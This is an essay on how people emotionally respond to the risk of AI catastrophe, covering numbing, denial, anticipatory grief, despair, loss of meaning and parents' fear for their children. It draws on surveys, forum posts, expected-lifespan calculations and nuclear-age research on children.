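Experiments suggest that a concrete, personal story makes other distant risks feel closer. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with about 1,900 people in total. Some worked with an AI to write a story about their own lives after a cut in science funding or a cyberattack on satellites. Others read an expert's story on the same subject or wrote about something unrelated.

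Writing about their own lives made people feel closer to the risk than reading the expert's story did, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. With an effect of that size, the average person who wrote about their own life felt closer to the risk than about 64% of those who read the expert's story. The effect on policy support varied more. Compared with the expert's story, the personal one raised support by 0.54 standard deviations for satellite security but only 0.16 for science funding. Neither study was about AI catastrophe, and feeling close to a risk is not the same as fearing it, but the results fit the reports that a scenario can make a risk feel closer without necessarily changing what someone thinks should be done about it.

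### Why feeling lags behind belief

Carlsmith says he didn't feel afraid mainly because the danger was too abstract for him to picture. He quotes Grace's reply that abstraction is a fact about a person's mind, not about the world, since the Second World War was abstract in 1935.

A risk without precedent is harder to picture. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that people engage poorly with dangers they can't relate to their own experience. They say that when the television film *The Day After* showed nuclear war to a mass audience in 1983, it was easier to imagine because many people still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War.

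They also asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 messages about AI and choose those most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. This doesn't necessarily show a gap between belief and feeling. Respondents may have passed over the messages about existential risk because they didn't believe them or didn't think a petition could help.

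Other people's calm may also keep someone from feeling afraid. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Three-quarters of the students who were alone reported the smoke, but only a tenth of those who sat with two actors who ignored it did. A reader of Carlsmith's essay recalled something similar from early 2020. The reader had expected COVID-19 to kill hundreds of thousands of people and had urged the university to move classes online, but felt the shock only when the university did so and life around them began to change.

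When the risk is AI, the people around us mostly carry on as usual. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) observes that public talk of extinction faded as people began using AI for work, school and planning their children's birthday parties.

The American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton offered a different explanation, which he called psychic numbing. In the 1960s he studied survivors of the Hiroshima bomb and found that many had stopped feeling anything while people died around them. Lifton thought this numbness protected them from feeling completely helpless and could be temporary.

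He later applied the idea to people who had never been near a nuclear explosion. In an interview on Columbia University's *Dr. Robert Jay Lifton*, he defines numbing as a "diminished capacity or inclination to feel". He says Americans understood that the hydrogen bomb could end the world but pushed the fear out of awareness. Officials encouraged this by enlisting psychiatrists and theologians to calm the public, though Lifton believes numbing would have happened anyway. In *InnerViews* (2021) he also warns of numbing among professionals, which might apply to researchers who casually discuss the probability of extinction.

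A clear picture of the risk should produce fear in people who haven't felt any because the risk is too abstract. People who are numb already have the fear but are holding it back, and a clearer picture might make them hold it back harder. Lifton's nuclear example suggests that abstraction can't explain every case, because people had seen photographs of Hiroshima. Carlsmith's story fits abstraction better, since he became afraid when he had something concrete to look at. Numbing is hard to confirm, because people can't report a feeling they aren't aware of, and an observer can't easily tell them apart from people who have no fear to hold back.

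### Numbness, denial, disbelief and calm

Imagine that a woman tells her friends over dinner that AI could kill them all within 20 years, and none of them looks worried.

Maria agrees and puts the risk at 20%. She can explain the argument well but feels flat when she thinks about it, though she used to feel more. She may be numb. David changes the subject whenever it comes up. He has never found a fault in the argument but insists that it can't be true. That is closer to denial, the refusal to accept something despite good reason to believe it. Lifton distinguished numbness from denial when he said that people's response to nuclear weapons "can no longer be pure denial", because some part of them recognises the danger.

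Priya has read the argument and feels little because she puts the risk at one in a thousand, since she doubts that AI systems will develop goals of their own. Tom agrees with Maria's estimate of 20%. He was upset for an evening when he first heard the argument but has been cheerful since. He was just as calm before his heart operation, so the most likely explanation is his temperament.

People can also see a danger clearly and choose not to dwell on it. In the Hinton interview, the host recalled Elon Musk saying he lives in suspended disbelief about AI, which the host took to mean that Musk mostly doesn't think about it.

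Surveys can show that the gap between belief and worry is common but can't explain it. Rethink Priorities' *AI surveys*, from 2023, estimated that 68% of American adults worried little or not at all in daily life about AI's possible harms. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction this century was 15%. Since at least half of adults gave 15% or more, at least 18% of adults must have combined an estimate that high with little or no daily worry. Some of them may be like Maria and some like Tom. Others may have given a pollster a number they had never thought about.

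### Are doubters only protecting themselves?

Some people who fear AI say that those who doubt the risk can't bear to believe in it. A. Nobody, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the strongest form of this claim. The writer argues that AGI will inevitably wipe out humanity, and lists common replies, such as that people may find a way to control AGI or that there are too many unknowns. The writer considers all of these "psychological defense mechanisms" rather than logical objections.

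But the dispute is about whether people can control AGI. If every objection counts as a psychological defence, no objection can count against the argument, even if the argument is flawed.

A milder version, that people sometimes doubt the risk to protect themselves, deserves more attention. Trippenbach and colleagues appeal to terror management theory, which holds that people reminded of death defend themselves by clinging to their existing view of the world. The theory has a large literature, but 21 laboratories repeated one of its classic experiments and reported in 2022 that they could not reproduce the effect. Bengio gives better evidence of self-protection. He says it is painful to think that one's work may be very destructive, and that people tend to brush such thoughts aside or find comfort in reassuring arguments. But he was describing researchers who build AI, and most doubters have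 no career in AI to defend.

People can look closely at the argument that AI poses an existential risk and still reject it, so avoidance doesn't explain all doubt. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about AI and had them examine each other's arguments. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Long exposure to opposing views did little to close the gap. The study doesn't show how common avoidance is, because people who avoid the subject are unlikely to join such a project.

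Ordinary doubters also give reasons. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined why some Americans rejected the 2023 statement on extinction risk. About 23% of them did not think AI would cause extinction, and about 9% said people would keep it under control. Many thought other problems were more urgent. Among academic critics, El Louadi (2025) goes further in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, re-examining the whole chain of reasoning from AI to extinction. Doubters can give reasons that aren't their real motives, but so can people who are afraid.

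People can also have motives for believing in a coming catastrophe, since the belief can bring a sense of importance, a community or a career. Carlsmith suspects that if the danger turns out to be a fantasy, the fantasy will be connected with the believers' own flaws. Bengio asks people on both sides to examine the emotions behind their certainty.

Even if the diagnosis is correct and David refuses to believe in the danger because it frightens him, the danger may still be small. His friends would learn more about the risk from Priya's reasons than from his motives.

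## Fear of death and grief for the expected future

People who come to feel the danger often use the word "doom" for several different reactions. A woman who reads a forecast of catastrophe might lie awake picturing her own death (fear of death), cry over the old age she had expected to share with her husband (anticipatory grief), decide that nothing anyone does will help (despair), or stop seeing the point of her evening class (loss of meaning). These reactions often occur together, but a person can have one without the others, and an argument that calms someone who is afraid may not help someone who is grieving.

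### Fear of one's own death

Fear of death is dread of one's own death. Most people know they are mortal but rarely feel it. A comment on *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025), a LessWrong post by Ruby, describes how that changed for one reader. At 35, the reader had seen few deaths in the family and felt like a permanent observer watching a livestream of their own life. They could easily imagine the stream stopping but struggled to imagine the observer stopping. Then an illness and some alarming AI news came at about the same time, and the reader had panic attacks for months, which the news alone might not have caused.

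*Today might be my last birthday* (2026) describes turning 26 and believing that people had between six months and three years left to persuade everyone else of the danger. One commenter replied that any day could always have been the last, because of car crashes and blood clots, but granted that the background risk is now much higher for many people. An American in their mid-twenties has roughly a one in a thousand chance of dying in a given year. If they also see a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe that year, they think they are about 50 times more likely to die than usual.

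An early version of the post opened by calling this the first birthday the writer thought might be their last. Two of the three people who gave feedback said it sounded suicidal, so the writer changed it. The post is about wanting to live, and the writer ends it by hoping for at least eight billion birthdays a year until the end of the universe. But friends can't always tell whether someone is afraid of dying or wants to die, and the safest thing is to ask directly.

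### Grief for people who are still alive

The psychiatrist Erich Lindemann described anticipatory grief in 1944, after seeing it in women whose relatives had gone to war. He thought it might make a man's death easier to bear but could cause trouble if he came back. Some soldiers returned to find that their wives no longer loved them and wanted a divorce. Lindemann thought this happened because the women had already mourned their husbands and let them go.

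Ruby grieves for everyone at once. The best comparison Ruby can find is having a loved one with a terminal illness, who has a small but uncertain number of years left and no known treatment, though someone might still discover one. But Ruby has the illness too, as does everyone Ruby loves or could ever love. Ruby therefore lacks the comfort that dying people often take in knowing that their families and the things they care about will carry on.

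The comparison is weakest on the prognosis. A doctor who gives a patient two years relies on records of what happened to many people with the same disease. One commenter objected that Ruby's guess that there might be a 3% or 5% chance of things going well relies on arguments about an event that has never happened. Another thought the comparison worked only for people who were nearly certain of doom. Someone who puts the risk at 10% is more like a patient with an early cancer that nine in ten people survive. That patient may well be frightened, but it would be strange for them to mourn as if the outcome were settled.

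### Losing a very long life

Ruby also had more to lose than most people. As a child, Ruby was religious and believed in an immortal soul. Ruby soon came to believe in radical life extension instead, and expected to live for thousands of years with friends and family. A speech at Ruby's wedding in 2015 expressed hope for a time when lovers never need to die. Ruby is not sure of ever having strongly felt that life would end at about 80, so the recent news about AI made Ruby confront the prospect of dying at an ordinary age as well as that of dying early.

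Hopes of living far beyond a normal lifespan are common on LessWrong. *varieties of doom* describes the community as driven by the "age-old quest to defeat death", with time as its enemy. A 35-year-old who now expects to die at 45 has lost 35 years if they had expected to live to 80, but 955 if they had expected to live to 1,000. The same forecast may therefore cause deeper grief in this community than elsewhere.

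The reader who had panic attacks questioned whether that long future had ever been realistic. The technology that could end ageing could also end humanity, and the reader doubted that governments and markets had ever been capable of managing it. If they hadn't, people like Ruby were grieving for a future they had never had a realistic chance of reaching. Ruby replied that the hope had been justified, though not obviously, because there had once seemed to be much more time to solve the problem.

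The grief is real even if the reader is right. Many of Bernard Madoff's investors received statements showing profits that had never existed, and when his fraud collapsed in 2008 they still lost the retirement they had planned. The mirage argument could lessen anger, though. Ruby blames the coming doom on people who could have chosen not to build the technology, and it is harder to be angry about something that was always going to happen.

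### Despair

Despair is the conviction that things will end badly and that nothing one does can change that. Fear usually pushes people to act against the threat, and grieving people can still work hard, but people in despair see no reason to try. *an appeal to people who are smarter than me please help me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes feeling "paralysed". The writer had only school-level maths, some basic HTML and no influence in the media, and so could see no way to help. They also found it extremely hard to motivate themselves to save money, look after their mental health or look for a job they liked.

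Despair can also accompany frantic effort. In December 2025 a university student published *turning 20 in the probable pre apocalypse* on LessWrong. The student wrote that everything felt hopeless, because their effect on the risk from AI would almost certainly round down to zero, but also extremely urgent, because there might be no later chance to try. The student was already working on AI safety and reported being happy on most days, while feeling more grief than the average person. When some readers worried about burnout, the student said that the post sounded more depressed than intended.

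One reader argued that having only a tiny effect is no reason for hopelessness. The reader said that nobody should expect to cut the risk by a whole percentage point, and that 0.01% or 0.0001% is a more sensible target. With about eight billion people alive, even the smaller reduction, one in a million, would save 8,000 lives on average if the risk is extinction, though nobody can tell whether they have achieved it. The reader also recommended believing in oneself, since morale spreads, but the student was wary of adopting a belief because it is good for morale. The student preferred to admit that the effort would probably not be enough and to make it anyway, since things are "not yet literally hopeless".

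Several young people replied that they felt the same and had nobody to tell. A 21-year-old final-year computer science student had spent much of a term in an "existential-depressive cycle" and had met no one in town who cared about the possibility of a singularity. The student suspected that some of this was the usual unhappiness of being young. The grief researcher Kenneth Doka coined the term "disenfranchised grief" in 1989 for grief that other people don't recognise as legitimate, such as grief for an ex-husband or a secret lover. People who grieve over AI are often in this position, because few neighbours would comfort someone upset about a forecast as they might comfort a family with a dying parent.

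A 51-year-old professor told the post's author that they were extremely likely to reach their thirties and forties, and would probably live past 100. Another reader asked what "extremely likely" meant as a number. The question is natural for someone distressed by a probability, since a 99% chance of surviving is far more comforting than an 80% chance.

### Mourning an ordinary life that AI might improve

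In 2025, another LessWrong writer looked at his only pair of winter boots and thought he would probably never buy another, because he lives somewhere warm and doubts that the world as we know it will last more than a decade. He thinks it more likely than not that AI will kill everyone within 20 years. He also expects his life to be much better, on average, than it would have been without recent AI progress, but he mourns the normal life he had planned, including raising a family in a world like today's.

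The first two attitudes sound contradictory but are compatible, because one is about what will probably happen and the other is about the average of everything that could happen. He imagines a button that has a 60% chance of killing him and a 15% chance of sending him to a utopia for billions of years. Suppose the utopia would last 10 billion years and he would otherwise live for another 50.

| Outcome | Chance | Years of life | Contribution to the average |
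|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary life | 25% | 50 | 12.5 years |
| Utopia | 15% | 10 billion | 1.5 billion years |

If he pressed the button, he would live about 1.5 billion years on average, although he would most likely die at once. He says he would be very scared to press it, even though that average is much longer than an ordinary life.

The mourning is consistent with both beliefs because people grieve for particular things, which a gain elsewhere doesn't bring back. A couple who leave a poor village for a rich city may be sure they were right to go and still miss the village. The writer considers whether a friendly AI could give him back his old plans in a perfect simulation, but says this would feel less real and less like what he wants.

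Some readers challenged the average. One pointed out that he had left out futures in which AI keeps people alive in misery. If these were as likely as utopia, lasted as long and were as bad as utopia is good, the two would cancel out. His life would then no longer look better on average, and he would have even more reason to mourn.

Another reader thought that mourning makes sense now but won't once utopia arrives, because people can see what they will lose but can't yet see the better things that will replace it. He may be right about how he will feel, but that doesn't make his present grief a mistake. The couple may stop missing their village after ten years in the city, but they still lost something when they left. A greater danger may be that ordinary life continues after all, and someone who has spent years mourning it could find, like the soldiers' wives, that they are no longer attached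 to it.

### When familiar life ends either way

In 2023 another writer on LessWrong put the chance that AI would cause extinction at perhaps 10–20%, but felt more distress than that number seemed to explain. Much of the distress was about the other 80–90%. Even if everyone survived, the writer expected superhuman AI to end or badly disrupt many of the things that made life good, such as writing, taking pride in a skill and having friends who are useful to one another. The writer didn't trust that the replacements would be good. The writer suggested that people would be less relaxed about this if the coming change were smaller and easier to picture, such as being forced to move to New York City.

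*thoughts on the eve of agi* (2025) was written by a student of computer science and mathematics who judged that GPT-4 was already better than they were at both. After months of mild anxiety, the student worried most about having "so little part" in the future.

Many readers of the 2023 post were more hopeful, and several brought up chess. Computers have beaten the best players since the 1990s, yet people still enjoy learning the game. One keen player enjoyed it even though they thought a grandmaster would beat them in at least nine games out of ten.

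The chess example works well for anything people do for its own sake. It works less well for a doctor who is proud that patients need her, since a hospital has no reason to keep an inferior doctor so that she can enjoy the challenge. One reader felt that struggling with a problem would lose something if a machine that could solve it were available. Another thought that a world in which machines did everything better would be worse than sudden death. That reader wanted to be useful and to have some influence over events, and other readers wondered how much of this was a wish to win contests that other people must lose.

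### Does every generation lose its world?

One reply is that this happens to everyone. A reader of the 2023 post said that someone in every century had probably felt the same about the next one. Another suggested replacing "AI" with "industrial revolution" and pointed out that most people would rather live today than in the Middle Ages.

The writer answered that people in the past were often right to think that things they loved would soon be gone, and that this was sad even when the change was good overall. A handloom weaver who lost his trade in the 1820s was not wrong to grieve, even though his great-grandchildren would have antibiotics.

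Still, if AI does what its developers expect, this loss would differ from earlier ones in several ways. Earlier machines mostly replaced muscle or did narrow calculations, and people moved to work that needed judgement. AI could take over that work too, and within a few years, whereas many older trades declined slowly enough for workers' children to learn something else. People may also be unable to opt out. One reader expected some communities to ban AI and carry on as before, but another compared this to countries giving up firearms and being conquered by those that kept them. And if AI causes human extinction, there will be no later generation to grow up thinking of the new world as normal.

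Ruby, who was born in 1990, had assumed that the present felt disorienting because life had been calmer before, and that young people who had known nothing else would find it normal. The post about turning 20 made Ruby doubt this. A 15-year-old commented that they weren't sure of having a normal time at high school and found it strange to see people worry about their twenties and thirties.

Older readers disagreed about how new the feeling was. One in their mid-thirties thought the post partly described what being 20 had always felt like. Another, in their fifties, had grown up expecting nuclear war, and later expecting natural resources to run out, but thought nothing in those years compared with the current rate of change. A third asked how anyone who has lived through only one stretch of history could judge it special. Nuclear war didn't happen, but that is weak evidence that people were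 wrong to fear it, because few of them would have survived to discuss it if it had.

### Alex and the point of flossing

Loss of meaning is the sense that ordinary goals are no longer worth pursuing. It can affect someone who is neither frightened nor sad. A psychotherapist who treats people working on AI safety describes a client called Alex, with identifying details changed. Alex was a machine learning engineer at a company trying to slow or stop ageing. He came to believe that AGI would either destroy humanity or create a utopia and cure ageing. His work seemed useless in either case, so he quit. He also wondered whether he should bother to invest, exercise or even floss.

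Alex's argument depends on there being only two possible outcomes, both soon. If AGI takes 40 years, or arrives and turns out to be bad at biology, people will need the treatments he was working on. Even if the utopia does come, his argument is weaker than it looks. Suppose AI cures ageing in 2045. A drug that gives old people five more years in 2040 would keep some of them alive until the cure, after which they might live for centuries. Exercise could do the same for Alex, so the chance of utopia is a reason for him to look after himself. Flossing would also help stop his gums bleeding within a few weeks, whatever happens with AI.

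### Does a short future make present goals pointless?

The therapist sees Alex's problem as a sharper version of an old one, since everybody dies eventually. The philosopher Thomas Nagel discussed the old version in his 1971 essay "The Absurd". He argued that if nothing we do now will matter in a million years, then by the same reasoning nothing that will be true in a million years matters now, including the fact that our actions won't matter then. He also pointed out that many actions need no further justification, such as taking an aspirin for a headache.

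Another philosopher, Samuel Scheffler, gave reasons to take Alex more seriously. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after they die. Scheffler expects that most people would still be deeply upset, and that many would lose interest in projects such as curing cancer. He concludes that much of what people value depends on others living after them. If he is right, expecting extinction can make a person's work feel meaningless even if they don't fear their own death.

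Nagel and Scheffler are easier to reconcile if we ask when a goal's benefits arrive. A pension is worth nothing to someone who dies at 40, but friendships and good dinners are worth having whatever happens later. Even goals with distant rewards lose value only in proportion to the chance that the reward never comes. If Alex thinks there is a 40% chance that he will live to old age in a world where money still matters, his savings are worth about 40% as much to him as they would be if he were certain of it.

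Some goals become more attractive when the future looks short. *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* advises readers to take the family trip to Italy now. If AGI goes well, they will be so much richer by 2040 that the money saved by staying home will add little to their lives, and if it goes badly, they may be dead. Like Alex's argument, this one considers only the very good and very bad outcomes. A family that spends everything could be in trouble if the result is somewhere in between, so the paper also tells readers not to max out their credit cards.

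Ruby makes a similar point by imagining someone who has a million dollars in cash and loses $999,000 of it in a fire. Nobody would then burn the last $1,000. This is a good reply to the claim that a short life has no value, but it may not help someone who already agrees and still can't get out of bed. Ruby suspects that predicting doom can make people depressed and that depression makes their predictions gloomier.

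People with similar beliefs about the risk can differ completely in how much meaning they find in life. A university teacher who replied to *are you living in accordance with your stated ai timelines* sees a high risk that AI or something else will soon greatly threaten humanity. The teacher loves the job, spends time with family, has nothing left that they must do before dying, and would carry on exactly as before. The teacher's parents also own four houses in a Swedish forest in case of apocalypse.

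## Fear for one's children

Some parents can think calmly about their own death but not about their child's. Bengio already had technical reasons to doubt that AI systems would behave well, but the World Economic Forum (2026) reports that his alarm was more emotional than intellectual. He was thinking about a one-year-old grandchild who in 20 years would be "still just at the beginning of his life". In his 2023 article *Pausing AI developments isn't enough*, Yudkowsky imagined governments acting drastically enough to stop the most powerful AI. He wrote that he and his partner would hold each other and say that now "maybe Nina will live", referring to a young girl.

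### One mother's account

In *Feelings about the end of the world*, Hutchinson (2026) writes that her feelings about AI risk are mostly about her son. Her considered opinion is that the worst thing about the risk is that AI could wipe out or permanently reduce what is valuable in the universe for trillions of years. She likes to know what is coming, and the idea of a century's changes in one year terrifies her, but that "pales in comparison" to the idea that her son might not reach adulthood.

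For most of her adult life, her biggest fear was that her husband would die. Recently she was shaken to learn that a friend's spouse had a condition with a 1% chance of being fatal. She isn't confident that humanity has even a 99% chance of surviving transformative AI, so her son may face a greater risk than her friend's spouse does.

Hutchinson finds the thought of her husband's death slightly less sad if she imagines dying too, but this doesn't help when she thinks about her son. Part of what people dread about a husband's death is having to live without him, and dying at the same time would spare them that. If Hutchinson mainly feared missing her son, imagining dying with him should help in the same way. Since it doesn't, she seems to fear what he would lose. She writes that he will be "such a wonderful man", and she can't bear the idea that he might not live to become one. This matters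 for AI in particular because she still fears a catastrophe that would kill everyone, even though it would leave no bereaved parents.

When she gets drawn too far into these thoughts, she reminds herself that he is a happy child and that it is good that he has been alive at all. A friend also pointed out that AI will lengthen his life on average, because it could lengthen it so much if things go well. She finds this surprisingly reassuring.

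She also limits how long she thinks about the subject. She wants to know in concrete detail which futures are likely, but she doesn't want to dwell on how they make her feel. She thinks she could come to terms with many things by facing them, but fears that her son's death isn't one of them. If she stares too hard at what she expects, she writes, "I'll break". She compares her approach to measuring the sun's brightness with instruments to avoid going blind. She says she doesn't know whether this caution is realistic or paranoid, and thinks other people may do better by examining their feelings.

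Hopeful people can evidently fear for their children as strongly as anyone. Hutchinson isn't gloomy by temperament, and she sometimes has a calm sense that the world will work itself out, though she says she has no evidence for it.

### Death, suffering and a life the parent can't picture

A parent may fear that their child will die young, that the child will suffer, or that they can no longer imagine the child's life well enough to prepare for it. These fears need different answers, and each differs from what people fear for themselves.

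A 40-year-old who dies in an AI catastrophe loses perhaps 40 years of life, but has already grown up, fallen in love and found out what they are good at. A five-year-old loses about 80 years and nearly all of those experiences. Adults can also try to make peace with their own death, but they can't do that on a child's behalf, and most parents think it is their job to keep the child alive. Parents who have spent years fitting stair gates and car seats may find it especially hard to face a danger that no parent can do much about.

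One answer to the fear of early death is that a short, happy life is still worth having. In *Raising children on the eve of AI*, Wise (2024), a mother of three in Boston, finds this fairly clear. She thinks most children enjoy life from about the age of one, so another 5, 10 or 20 years would be very worthwhile for hers. Her older children, when asked, said they were glad to be alive even if humans don't last much longer. Wallace (2025), in *The Techno Optimist's Guide to Future-Proofing Your Child*, credits Wise's essay with expressing "a new kind of parenting anxiety".

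But Wise points out that her reasoning assumes the worst case is death rather than a dystopia or torture. She finds those cases very difficult to think about and hasn't worked through them. Hutchinson has hardly looked at s-risks, meaning risks of suffering on an enormous scale, because the thought of her son suffering without end is "absolutely intolerable". An adult who fears pain can at least imagine understanding it or deciding how much to put up with, but a small child could do neither, and a parent who pictures this also imagines being unable to help. Earlier good years are little comfort because the parent fears what comes after them.

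The third fear is of not knowing what children's lives will look like, even if nothing terrible happens. One of Hutchinson's friends finds it hard to make normal decisions because it is no longer clear what being a parent will look like at each stage of a child's life. Wise mostly imagines her children going to college and getting jobs, "but with better phones". She finds the alternatives hard to imagine, and sometimes feels as if she were training blacksmiths or shoemakers in 1750, shortly before the arrival of factories.

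Fear for one's children resembles future shock, except that the parent is choosing for someone else. A programmer who loses her job to AI can look at what work is available and retrain, but her daughter's school has to decide what to teach now, and nobody will know for 15 years whether it chose well. A parent who expects AI to bring a utopia may have this fear and neither of the others.

### A toddler's longer future

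Another parent's fear came from estimating how long his children would live. Jon Cefalu, who helps run an AI safety start-up, asked on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is anyone else also getting more worried about hard takeoff AGI scenarios?* (A hard takeoff is a very sudden jump from ordinary AI to superintelligence.) He reasoned that his two toddlers should live to at least 110 if they eat well, exercise and benefit from new medicine. He therefore considers it a "near-certainty" that a transformative and extremely dangerous AI will arrive in their lifetimes. He ranks it with nuclear war as one of the two greatest threats to their lives, and also wonders what jobs will be left when they finish college.

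He is right that a long life makes it more likely that a child will see AGI. Suppose AGI has a 2% chance of arriving each year until it does. A 35-year-old parent who lives to 80 then has a 60% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.98⁴⁵ ≈ 0.60), while a two-year-old who lives to 110 has an 89% chance. The same forecast can therefore worry parents more for their children than for themselves.

But living to see AGI is very different from dying as a child. On the same assumption, the chance that AGI arrives before the two-year-old turns 18 is only 28%. If it arrives when they are 75, it might still be a disaster, but they will have had a full life first. Cefalu's calculation also doesn't cover how dangerous AGI will be, which he takes from his other beliefs about the technology.

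One reader said that their once intellectual worries had recently turned into actual fear. Another parent answered Cefalu with "Nope". This parent doesn't expect their children to live for thousands of years, considers long-range forecasts very unreliable, and trusts people to adapt to AI as they did to nuclear weapons, climate change and COVID-19. Cefalu's base case needs only 110 years, so doubts about much longer lives don't affect it. The point about forecasts is stronger, since a date nobody can predict could fall well after his children have grown up.

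### The father who had seen worse odds

Ulf Graf lectures on global catastrophes and has a two-year-old son. In a comment on Hutchinson's essay, he says he shares her thoughts about a child who might not reach adulthood. He thinks about this every day, but it doesn't bother him very much.

Graf's son spent the start of his life in a neonatal intensive care unit and, Graf says, "had worse odds back then", but is now happy and healthy. Graf considers the risk from global catastrophes unacceptably high, but he still thinks his son is more likely than not to reach old age. He expects that his own efforts won't decide the outcome and takes comfort in how many other people are trying. He also thinks that knowing about the danger has made him a more attentive parent and more grateful for each moment with his son.

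Hutchinson and Graf both compare AI to a medical emergency but draw opposite lessons. Hutchinson noticed that a 1% risk of death was enough to frighten her, so a larger risk should be worse, while Graf had already lived through a larger one. His experience is a good reason to believe that a parent can cope with bad odds, but it isn't evidence about how AI will turn out. A father whose baby had died in the same unit might feel very differently about a 10% risk.

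Graf was very anxious when he was younger, and says that more than 95% of his problems disappeared once he realised that worrying is itself a problem people can do something about. He argues that there is no need to worry about a danger, whether or not you can do something about it. Not worrying about dangers you can't affect is reasonable advice, though few people can follow it at will. But he leaves out that worry sometimes gets people to act on the dangers they can affect. A parent who hears that a local playground has broken glass in the sand probably should worry until somebody has cleared it up.

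### Does a longer average life help?

The claim that reassured Hutchinson is easiest to examine with invented figures. Suppose a five-year-old would ordinarily live for another 80 years, but AI gives her a 20% chance of dying ten years from now, a 70% chance of an ordinary life and a 10% chance of living for another 300 years.

| Outcome | Chance | Years ahead | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
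| Early death | 20% | 10 | 2 years |
| Ordinary life | 70% | 80 | 56 years |
| Very long life | 10% | 300 | 30 years |
| Average | | | 88 years |

The child's average lifespan rises from 80 years to 88. But her chance of dying before adulthood also rises to 20%, from well under 1% for a healthy child in a rich country.

The average lifespan of 88 may give some comfort to a parent who wants above all for the girl to live as long as possible, but not to one who is afraid that she won't grow up, because that has become far more likely. In 100 versions of her future, she dies at 15 in 20 of them. The ten in which she lives for centuries raise the average, but they don't help her in the 20 where she dies. Hutchinson's fear is that her son won't reach adulthood, which may be why her relief surprised her. The average may simply have reminded her that the technology she dreads could also be very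 good for him.

The average also depends heavily on the length of the longest life, which is the figure people know least about. If it is 200 years instead of 300, the girl's average is 78, and AI has shortened her expected life. The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses 1,400 years, the average lifespan if people always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. With that figure, her average is 198 years. It would still be 149 if she had a 90% chance of dying at 15 and a 10% chance of living 1,400 years, but few parents would find that reassuring.

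Bostrom applies the argument to everyone now alive. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, unless it kills them at once. If the chance of that is x, building it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. For a child with 80 years ahead, the threshold is about 94%. Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient considering a risky operation. The comparison fits an old person in poor health better than a healthy child, and Bostrom agrees that the young can wait longer for AI to become safer.

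He also accepts that most people don't value a life in proportion to its length. Few would take a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once. He allows for this with a formula from health economics, in which doubling the length of a life makes it about 1.67 times as valuable. Without the other adjustments in his model, the formula makes the five-year-old's gamble worth the same as a certain 81 years, so nearly all the gain over her ordinary 80 disappears. A slightly more cautious parent, who valued lives by the square root of their length, would treat the gamble as equal to a certain 74 years and would reject it.

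A parent's answer can also depend on the child's health. If the girl has a disease that would ordinarily kill her in 15 years, the 80 in the table becomes 15. Her average then rises from 15 years to 42.5, and an AI catastrophe would shorten her life by only five years. Hutchinson similarly says that for someone whose child has cancer, the hope of a sudden medical breakthrough could easily eclipse many other emotions.

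In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a critic objected that calculations like the paper's leave out things people care about, such as their children having happy lives, or living in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed that people care about these things, and replied that concern for children favours a later arrival of superintelligence while concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one. In the paper he guesses that the two roughly cancel out across society. They needn't cancel out within a family. A woman with a healthy five-year-old and a dying mother could want AI to come later for her child's sake and sooner for her mother's.

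### What children in the nuclear age told researchers but not their parents

Earlier generations of parents also had to decide what to tell their children about the end of the world. Van Lente (2023) notes in *Children, adults and nuclear fear, 1945-1985* that parents' conversations with children about nuclear war left hardly any traces. Historians therefore have to rely on children's fiction and on what psychiatrists, doctors and educators published. Researchers did question the children, though.

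In 1962 and early 1963, the psychologist Sibylle Escalona and her colleagues asked 311 New York children aged 10 to 17 how the world might be different in about ten years, deliberately not mentioning war. The children predicted flying cars, robots and trips to the moon, but 70% also brought up war or peace, according to *Children's responses to the nuclear war threat* (Escalona, 1964). One answered only, "We be dead." Excluding one very pessimistic group in Harlem, 39% of the poorest children mentioned the possibility of war, compared with all of those from the most privileged families. Escalona thought poor children paid less attention to distant dangers because they were already worrying about money, school grades and gangs. Her team was still testing its questionnaire and collected some answers around the time of the Cuban missile crisis, so the percentages may not hold for other places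 or calmer years.

In *Children's and Adolescents' Perceptions of the Threat of Nuclear War* (1986), the psychiatrist Beardslee reviewed the studies that followed. The study with the best sampling was a yearly survey of more than 16,000 American high school seniors. The share of boys who said they often worried about nuclear war rose from 7% in 1976 to 31% in 1982. In 1982, more than a third of all pupils agreed that nuclear or biological annihilation would probably be humanity's fate within their lifetimes. Most also agreed that the human race had come through tough times before and would do so again.

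Surveys of young people's fear of nuclear war gave very different results depending on the question. In 1983 John Goldenring and Ronald Doctor gave 913 Californians aged 11 to 19 a list of 20 possible worries, and 58% were worried or very worried about nuclear war. That worry ranked third, after a parent's death and bad grades. When other researchers asked 356 Chicago pupils an open question about the world's problems, only about a fifth mentioned nuclear war or nuclear energy. Surveys that ask people whether they worry about extinction from AI could similarly inflate the number who say they do.

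Goldenring and Doctor also found that 51% of the young Californians had never spoken to their parents about nuclear war, and 39% had done so only a few times. They had learned about it mainly from television, school and newspapers. In Sweden, 63% of 917 teenagers seldom or never talked to anyone about their worries, and nearly half thought that adults were very little concerned. Beardslee thinks the adults avoided the subject because it was too painful for them, which would mean that many children mistook their parents' silence for indifference.

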